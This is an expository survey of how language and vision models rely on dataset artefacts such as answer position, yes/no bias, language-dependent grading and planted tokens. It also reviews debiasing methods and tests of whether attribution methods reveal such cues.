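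Answer options can also help a model that sees the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models, from small ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to a model's wider performance only if the model reasoned before it saw the options. If it reasoned afterwards, it could use information in the options, for example by ruling some out.

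### The position of the right answer

Some models favour an option because of where it appears in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this with MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. They put every correct answer under A, then repeated the test with B, C and D. Position bias is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across these four runs:

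Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

A model that ignores position has a Δ of about zero, and one that always answers "A" has a Δ of 100 points. The table gives Δ in percentage points for six of the eight models, run without their built-in long reasoning. "Step by step" means the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
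|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The table supports this mainly for the smallest model. GPT-5.2 averages 4.4 points across the four prompts, only slightly below Qwen3-8B's 5.4. Asking models to reason step by step had a clearer effect, except on GPT-5.2.

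The prompt itself can introduce a bias. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered directly, adding five examples to the prompt raised its Δ from 1.6 to 10.1. The correct answers in such examples may be spread unevenly over the four letters, in which case the prompt acts like a small dataset with its own artefact.

The bias was often larger in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's Δ was 20.8 points in Chinese and between 4 and 6 in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's Δ stayed below 4 in all four languages. A more accurate model also has fewer questions on which position could matter, so a model with a low Δ on a fairly easy test like MMLU may have a higher one on harder questions.

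Models that reason at length showed the least position bias, and Li and colleagues call them nearly immune to it. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence comes from two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to reduce.

In another test, each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Moving that document to a different position changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.2 points on average across four languages, compared with 8.0 for Qwen3-1.7B.

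### A preference for "yes" or "no"

A model can also favour one answer whatever the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Some of the inferences are valid, such as from "she will probably come" to "she might come", while others, such as the reverse, are invalid. Each inference appears in a plain question ("Is it true that…?") and a negated one ("Is it false that…?"), and the negation reverses the expected answer.

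They averaged each model's accuracy over the two kinds of question where "yes" is correct, and did the same for "no". The lower of the two averages is the model's "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and random guessing gives a floor of 50%. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. The table shows values for five models in per cent.

| Model | Valid, plain (yes) | Invalid, plain (no) | Valid, negated (no) | Invalid, negated (yes) | Floor |
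|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 37.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 76.2 | 24.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 87.8 | 9.5 |

Qwen3-0.6B is clearly biased towards answering "yes". The stronger models' low minimum scores are less convincing evidence of reliance on such cues, because they come mostly from negated questions about invalid inferences, where some of the expected answers are doubtful. Suppose all we know is that she might come. It doesn't follow that she probably will, so the benchmark's expected answer to "Is it false that she will probably come?" is "yes". But the premise doesn't show that it's false either. In NLI terms, the benchmark treats a neutral pair as a contradiction, so a model that answers "no" may be reasoning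 correctly.

On plain questions, without negation, Opus 4.7 got at least 87% right for both valid and invalid inferences. Ten of the 29 models scored above 50% on both types. The other 19, most of them small, scored 50% or lower on at least one type.

Wording made a large difference for some strong models. Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 20.8% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, which may explain much of the drop. They switched off step-by-step reasoning or set it low wherever they could, so the results don't show what these models can do with more reasoning.

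### Graders that favour some languages

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such graders on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Four, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were general models that gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers.

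The general models' average marks differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. Changing the language shouldn't change how good an answer is, so language is a spurious cue here by the counterfactual definition. This bias appears to be linked to pre-training. The reward models gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

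The usual check on a grader doesn't detect this bias, because it tests whether the grader prefers the better of two answers in the same language, and adding half a point to both doesn't change their order. The problem appears when developers use one cut-off for all languages. The share of answers that reward models accepted then differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one example, a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

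Zhou and colleagues found similar gaps in two other graders, which they call frontier models. Acceptance rates differed by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, but the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that long reasoning removes every such bias.

Graders tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict. This explains only part of the effect, since language was still associated with the score after the researchers controlled for predictability.

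### Patterns left by a question generator

The most recent models in these studies appear in tests of causal reasoning. CLadder, released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that the program introduces artefacts into the questions it generates, even though being able to make new questions at any time seems to solve the problem of memorised tests.

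A typical CLadder question gives the chance of recovery with and without a treatment, and asks whether the treatment makes recovery more likely. In general, comparing the two numbers isn't enough to answer this, since healthier people may be more likely to take the treatment. But in CLadder, the comparison nearly always gives the right answer. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of the text reached 87% accuracy, about the same as current language models.

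Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions they gave to models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Deleting the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 points. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a careful reasoner without that description might also compare the two numbers. Removing some or all of the probabilities is a better test, since nobody could then calculate the answer. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

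Small changes to a question could also greatly affect a model's accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. Newer models score higher, but better causal reasoning would also explain that, and their training data is secret. On CounterBench, a similar test from another team, every leading model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. This suggests that their success on CLadder doesn't carry over. Yet the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder's superficial features, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the language models had learned the same patterns, they should have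 done well there too, so they must be using different cues or failing CounterBench for some other reason.

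## Can reliance on artefacts be removed?

Researchers can reduce a model's reliance on particular artefacts, sometimes by a lot, but no known method removes all of it. Some methods change the training data, while others change how the model trains or edit the finished model. Many of them slightly lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because the artefacts help the model there.

### Deleting and reweighting examples

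Deleting the examples that give the label away can replace one artefact with another, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Many contradictions in SNLI contain "no". If we delete all of them, most of the remaining hypotheses with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word now signals that a pair is not a contradiction.

Filtering can also nearly remove a word from the data, as Gardner and colleagues point out. Only 13 of the SNLI training pairs that contain "nobody" are not contradictions, so deleting just enough contradictions to make the three labels equally likely would leave about 20 pairs, from which a model can hardly learn what the word means. Deletion also removes useful information, such as the fact that dogs are animals, which is part of why "animal" predicts entailment.

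Less direct filtering can work better. Gardner and colleagues examined "ambiguous" SNLI examples, on which a model's confidence in the correct label varied a lot during training. After they balanced the labels, far fewer words were significantly linked to a label than in a random SNLI sample of the same size. They checked only single words, so longer phrases could still have been linked to a label.

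Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more than others. Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI to make single words less predictive of the label. Models trained on the reweighted data were still strongly biased towards the labels those words had originally predicted, and their bias on two-word phrases got worse. Balancing the words in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop relying on them.

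### Counterfactual edits

Another approach is to add examples by making small changes to existing texts and giving each new version its correct label. Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits produce data without single-word artefacts.

A simplified version of their argument uses two labels, positive and negative. Suppose that a share *p* of the texts containing some word are positive. If the edits leave that word in place and change the label with probability *s*, the positive share among the edited texts is

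*p′* = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

When *s* is 1/2, *p′* is 1/2 whatever *p* was. When *s* is 1, *p′* is 1 − *p*, so a word that was 80% positive becomes 80% negative.

The full result also covers words that the edits add or remove. It allows two other solutions, but neither is practical. We could start with unbiased data, which would need no repair, or add every absent word to every text and remove every present one. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend edits that change the label about half the time for each edited word. They treat this as a guideline, because the proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes, which isn't true when people make the edits.

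Two existing sets of edits fit the guideline. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly linked to an answer. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals. This is probably because people turned positive reviews into negative ones by replacing words like "great" with words like "terrible", so the words still matched the labels.

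The guideline applies to edited texts used without the originals. If the dataset contains both, changing the label with every edit can work, because a word the edits leave in place then occurs equally often with both labels.

Román Jaimes used this approach on SNLI in December 2025, starting with hypotheses containing phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini then rewrote each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. For example, one new premise puts two boys on a trampoline indoors, which makes "The boys are outside" a contradiction instead of an entailment. Two language models checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

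This produced 14,631 new training pairs. An ELECTRA-Small model that had already been trained on SNLI was then trained further on these pairs and their originals. A second version, called dynamic balanced sampling, added an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI examples to each pass through the data, with a new sample each time. The last column below gives the share of 468 test cases in which the model labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly.

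| Training | SNLI accuracy (%) | Original and edited pair both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Further training on edited pairs and originals | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| The same, plus new SNLI samples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the drop from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the benefit. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the edits leave an artefact of their own. They turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is neutral. Any sign that a language model wrote the premise therefore rules out the neutral label. The test pairs were made the same way and have the same flaw. The study covers one small model and doesn't include an independent breaking test such as HANS.

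### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, leave the data alone and change the training instead. Their method, product of experts, uses a deliberately biased model to reduce the main model's incentive to learn a cue. For cues in the hypothesis, it works like this:

1. Train a biased model on the hypotheses alone, then stop updating it.
2. For each training example, multiply the biased model's probability for each label by the main model's probability for that label. Rescale the three results so that they add up to 1.
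3. Calculate the loss from these combined probabilities, and update only the main model.
4. At test time, use the main model alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap", and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives every label 1/3, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.90. If the main model also learns to give contradiction 0.90, the combined probability rises to

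(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994

The table shows how much the loss falls when the main model goes from giving all three labels equal probability to giving the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. In the last row, the premise describes an empty room, so the correct label is entailment.

| Training | Loss when guessing evenly | Loss at 0.90 for the correct label | Reduction |
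|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, either premise | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Product of experts, man in a cap | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Product of experts, empty room | 3.00 | 0.72 | 2.28 |

Learning that "nobody" means contradiction now reduces the loss by only a tenth as much as in ordinary training. Getting the exception right reduces it by more than twice as much as in ordinary training. If the biased model gives each label a probability of 1/3, the combined probabilities equal the main model's, and training proceeds as usual.

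The mathematical justification assumes that, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis that usually indicated the label, and a second token to the end that showed when the first was unreliable. The biased model received only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction. In these cases, on test data where the first token was random, the main model gave the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model's prediction fixed this.

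### Results on breaking tests

A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, so it can't help a main model with HANS. Clark and colleagues instead used a biased model based on measures of overlap. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method did slightly better on both, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. It weights each example by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, so exceptions to the cue count most.

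In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a very small language model as the biased model, so they did not have to name a cue. The small model received both sentences but had only 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, so it learned mostly simple patterns. They examined 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong. In 43%, it answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and in another 43%, it answered "entailment" when the two sentences had high word overlap.

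The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, averaged over six runs.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| Both losses combined | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 30 points, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 17, so part of the change came from BERT answering "entailment" less often. The average of the two rose from 62.4% to 68.8%.

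*UNMASK* reports a 2026 comparison, with three runs per method, in which product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.0% for RoBERTa. Better pre-training helped more than the repairs did, since RoBERTa with ordinary training scored higher than BERT with any repair tested, the best of which reached 65.0%.

The most recent results on SNLI, from April 2026, are reported in Mathew's *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. With this training, ELECTRA-Small's accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 test pairs. On 150 pairs with negation and word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six pairs. Scores on the study's own behavioural tests, such as those for negation and paraphrase, rose by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

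Mathew weighted the training examples and didn't multiply probabilities, despite the title. An example's weight falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident, even when that model is wrong. The method therefore gives less weight to exceptions such as the empty room, which are the most useful for training a model not to rely on the cue.

Mathew's main evidence of reduced bias is that the model matched the hypothesis-only model's predictions on 45.0% of examples, down from 49.85%. This is hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would match the hypothesis-only model's predictions whenever they were right. Mathew reports the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The first figure can't be correct for this comparison, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more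 than the reported 45.0% agreement. If the second figure is correct, 45.0% is about as much agreement as a perfect model would show.

### Protecting the worst-served group

High average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on a small group of examples. Dividing MultiNLI examples by label and by whether they contain negation gives six groups. For models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction, the hardest group is usually neutral pairs with negation. The matched development set has only 87 of these pairs, so they barely affect average accuracy. Worst-group methods train the model to do better on whichever group it handles worst.

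In *UNMASK*'s NLI tests, BERT with ordinary training got 62.1% right in its worst group. A worst-group method called SCER raised this to 73.9%, or about ten more correct examples. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the model's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, lowered it to 37.9%. But DFR was the best method on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, with groups based on the identities mentioned. There it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for product of experts. *UNMASK* suggests that retraining the last layer isn't enough for NLI because the cues are spread over all three labels.

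DFR's failure on NLI also shows that relying less on a cue doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *UNMASK*'s rewriting test, DFR reduced BERT's reliance on the cues by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts, but DFR's worst-group accuracy collapsed.

### Editing a model's internals

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. If a cue changes them in a consistent direction, researchers can try to remove that direction. Fu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *SWEET* (November 2026) with five open models that reason at length, using maths problems to which they had added an irrelevant condition.

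For each model, they chose up to 20 problems that it solved in the original version but not with the added condition. They compared its activations on the two versions to find directions associated with the failure. They then changed the output weights of the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to these directions. If *d* is a direction of length 1 and *W* holds the original output weights, the new weights are

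*W′* = *W* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*W*)

The edited parts can no longer contribute anything along *d*, but the rest of their output stays the same. The method needs no further training.

On average, accuracy rose by 11.8 points on problems with an irrelevant condition and by 2 points on the originals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 46.1% to 61.5% on the problems with an added condition. Activation steering, an older method that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, reached 52.7%.

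The gains carried over to sets of maths problems that Fu and colleagues hadn't used to find the directions. However, every set used the same kind of distraction, so the results don't show that the edit helps with other cues. One of the directions reflects what they call overthinking, where a model keeps doubting sound steps. Reducing that could help with any hard problem, which may be why scores on the original problems rose too.

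### Choosing which cue to remove

Most of these methods need someone to know or guess the cue. Balancing needs a list of words or phrases, worst-group training usually needs examples sorted into groups, and Fu and colleagues' method needs pairs built around a chosen distraction. Sanh and colleagues instead use a small model and assume that harmful cues are easy to learn. But some easily learned features are useful. When *UNMASK* used another method, LEACE, to erase the directions for sentiment words from a BERT model trained on film reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

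In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) describe a method that can be used without knowing which cue a model relies on. It tracks how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer, and may adjust the scores of the two answers depending on how that preference develops. They tested it on a Llama model, using hospital records for 16 diseases where the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Changing the stated gender changed 25.1% of the model's answers before the correction and 21.5% after it.

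Removing one cue can leave others in place. In Sanh and colleagues' tests, product of experts greatly improved BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs. But BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI's Hard examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, fell from 77.0% to 76.5%, so reducing its reliance on word overlap apparently didn't help with those examples.

A cue may remain in a model's activations even when it no longer affects the model's answers much. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the more strongly a model was pushed towards unbiased answers in training, the more information about the bias its internal representations contained. This may be because a model has to detect a cue to discount it, as Clark and colleagues' model did when it learned to cancel out the biased model's guess.

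## Do explanation methods reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

Most methods for removing a cue need someone to identify it first. To look for one with explanation methods, researchers train a model, find out which parts of the input mattered most to its answers, and check for anything that shouldn't matter. In experiments with planted cues, the right method can very reliably pick out a cue of one or two words, and several methods can confirm a visible cue that a person already suspects. Explanation methods are much less dependable at alerting people to a cue they weren't looking for.

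### Snow and hospital labels

The best-known success story is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it to be bad, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they used it to demonstrate LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an input that most affected an answer.

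The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photos with LIME's highlights. Before seeing the highlights, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier.

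LIME seems to have helped 13 students notice the snow cue. But nearly half of the students had already guessed it from the two mistakes, and no comparison group looked at the photos again without highlights. Snow is also easy to see and name.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text with artefacts they hadn't planted. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism partly by author names and header information. It scored 94.0% on test posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these features, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw the most important words for both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the one that would do better outside the newsgroups. This test is closer to real use than the wolf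 experiment, although the workers had a cleaner classifier for comparison, which a developer usually doesn't.

Another often-told story concerns hospital labels in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the first two systems.

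Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the first two systems. Heatmaps showed that the labels marking the left or right side of the body influenced this network, as did many other parts of the image.

However, the evidence of the problem came from the third hospital system and from an experiment in which the researchers varied the pneumonia rates, not from the heatmaps. When both training hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on outside X-rays as on new ones from those hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on new X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from the third. The heatmaps only illustrated how a network could recognise a hospital, and they explained a network trained for that task, not the one that detected pneumonia.

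### How attribution methods score a word

LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the prediction. Several such methods use gradients. A text classifier turns word *i* into a list of numbers, *x*ᵢ, and calculates a score *f* for each class. The gradient *g*ᵢ is a list of the same length, showing how fast *f* changes as each number in *x*ᵢ changes. The main methods use it as follows:

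- **Gradient:** the importance of a word is the length of its gradient, ‖*g*ᵢ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Some researchers take the plain average of the numbers instead.
- **Gradient times input:** the importance is *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ, which means multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's list and adding up the results.
- **Integrated gradients:** this method starts from a baseline *b* that stands for missing information, such as a row of zeros or blanked-out words, and moves from it to the real input in small steps. The importance is (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (average gradient over the steps). Averaging helps because the gradient can be close to zero at the real input when the model is already very confident.
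- **LIME:** this method needs no gradients. It hides random sets of words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the importance scores.

These definitions can give completely different scores. Suppose a word is represented by two numbers, (1, 1), and its gradient is (3, −3). The gradient's length is about 4.2, which suggests the word is important. But the gradient's average and gradient times input are both zero, which suggests it isn't.

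*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In one review, the word "eastwood" ranked highest of all the words by gradient length, lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the model relied on actors' names could therefore find support for either answer, depending on the method they chose.

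### Planting a shortcut in text

To find out which method is right, someone has to know what the model really relies on. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts in three datasets: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that are either toxic or not. They took random examples, inserted made-up tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and set the label according to the tokens, whatever the text said. They used three kinds of shortcut:

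- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a certain third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The second and third kinds imitate shortcuts that models learn from real text. For instance, BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone predicts nothing.

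Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models used the planted tokens. Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% of the planted test examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Since the rest of the text didn't help, the models trained on the altered data must have relied on the tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points, so they had also learned the normal task.

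A faithful method, one whose scores reflect what the model did, should rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning the first word for the single-token shortcut and the first two words for the others. The values are averages over the three datasets, calculated from the study's results. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

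| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient, average | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

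For BERT, the simplest method was almost perfect, while integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did much worse. For the LSTM, gradient times input was perfect on single tokens, but it missed more than half of them on BERT. No method was best for both models, and a method that succeeded with a single token didn't necessarily succeed with two.

The settings mattered nearly as much as the method. The integrated gradients in the table use a baseline of masked or unknown words. When the baseline was padding, the filler added to short texts, their precision for BERT on ordered pairs in SST2 fell from 71% to 14%. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its length turned the best method for BERT into one of the worst, presumably because positive and negative values cancel out. Bastings and colleagues note that another team, citing earlier work, had used the average and found single-token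 shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

A precision of about 50% on a two-token shortcut can mean that a method nearly always finds one token and misses the other. On the Wikipedia comments, someone using gradient length to explain the LSTM would have had to read the top 26 words of the ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the "in context" shortcut. With BERT, they were usually the top two words.

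These results suggest that explanation methods can help find a cue like "nobody" in a BERT-style NLI model, but they are weaker evidence for cues that aren't words. Word overlap, for example, is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, and highlights on "judge" and "actor" look the same whether the model compared who paid whom or only matched the words. Bastings and colleagues left out word overlap and grammatical patterns for this reason, doubting that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. They also tested only two kinds of model, each with a single training run, so the ranking of methods may not hold for today's much larger models.

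### Planted cues in images

Researchers have run more of these tests on images. One weakness of the earlier image tests was that a model may ignore a planted cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined a dataset in which the background perfectly matched the label. They found that a model could do well from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could be sure that the background was the right explanation.

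Zhou and colleagues solved this by giving bird photos random labels and then altering only the photos with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. Nothing else in the photos predicts the label, so a model that scores above 95% must be using the alteration. They then measured what share of the total importance fell on the altered region:

share = (sum of importance scores in the region) / (sum of importance scores in the whole image)

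All scores count as positive here. The share should be close to 100%, while a random map would give a share equal to the percentage of the image that the region covers. None of the five methods came close to 100% on every kind of alteration. The best was SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the parts of an image. It gave watermarks 82% of the importance when they affected 31% of the image, but gave blurred regions only 47% when they covered 36%, not much better than a random map. LIME had the lowest average share, 49%.

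A model can also rely on a cue's absence. If only one class of images has watermarks, a model can choose the other class because the watermark is missing, but an explanation method then has nothing in the image to highlight. The same problem arises in text if a model favours "entailment" because the hypothesis contains no negation.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

A developer looking for an unknown cue doesn't know which images to examine or what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the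 time, and as clean if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

They compared the models' attribution maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near zero for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Their three measures were:

- **Known cue:** how closely the maps of a model that relies on the tag, for images with the tag, match an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Higher is better.
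- **Cause for concern:** how similar the maps of the two kinds of model are for images without the tag. If they are very similar, someone who sees only such images has no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the maps of the two kinds of model are for images with the tag. A second version compares the clean model's maps with the ideal map for the other model. Lower is better for both.

The table shows the scores for hand X-rays with the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation removes negative signals while calculating the gradient.

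| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it a good deal when the model did not. On the dog photos, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean models, so a person looking at the maps could easily have mistaken a clean model for one that relied on the tag. The methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew what to look for.

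Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear sign of an unknown tag. The cause-for-concern scores support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the scores count as weak similarity by the study's own rule, so the maps of the two kinds of model did differ. The conclusion may still be right, because a difference wouldn't necessarily alert a reader to the tag. Judging the conclusion from the scores would also require knowing how much the maps of two clean models differ from each other.

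This measure also assumes that the person never sees an image with the cue. A developer's test images often come from the same source as the training images and contain the same tags. The students in the wolf experiment also saw images with the cue, which may partly explain why so many of them noticed the snow.

The study covers two other explanation methods, concept activation and influence functions. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept that a person defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe, but only if someone thought to test for them. Influence functions estimate which training examples most affected an answer. For an image with a tag, they tended to return training images with tags, which helps only if someone chooses such an image and notices what the results have in common.

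### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Model with cue, no warning | Clean model, warning | Model with cue, warning |
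|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

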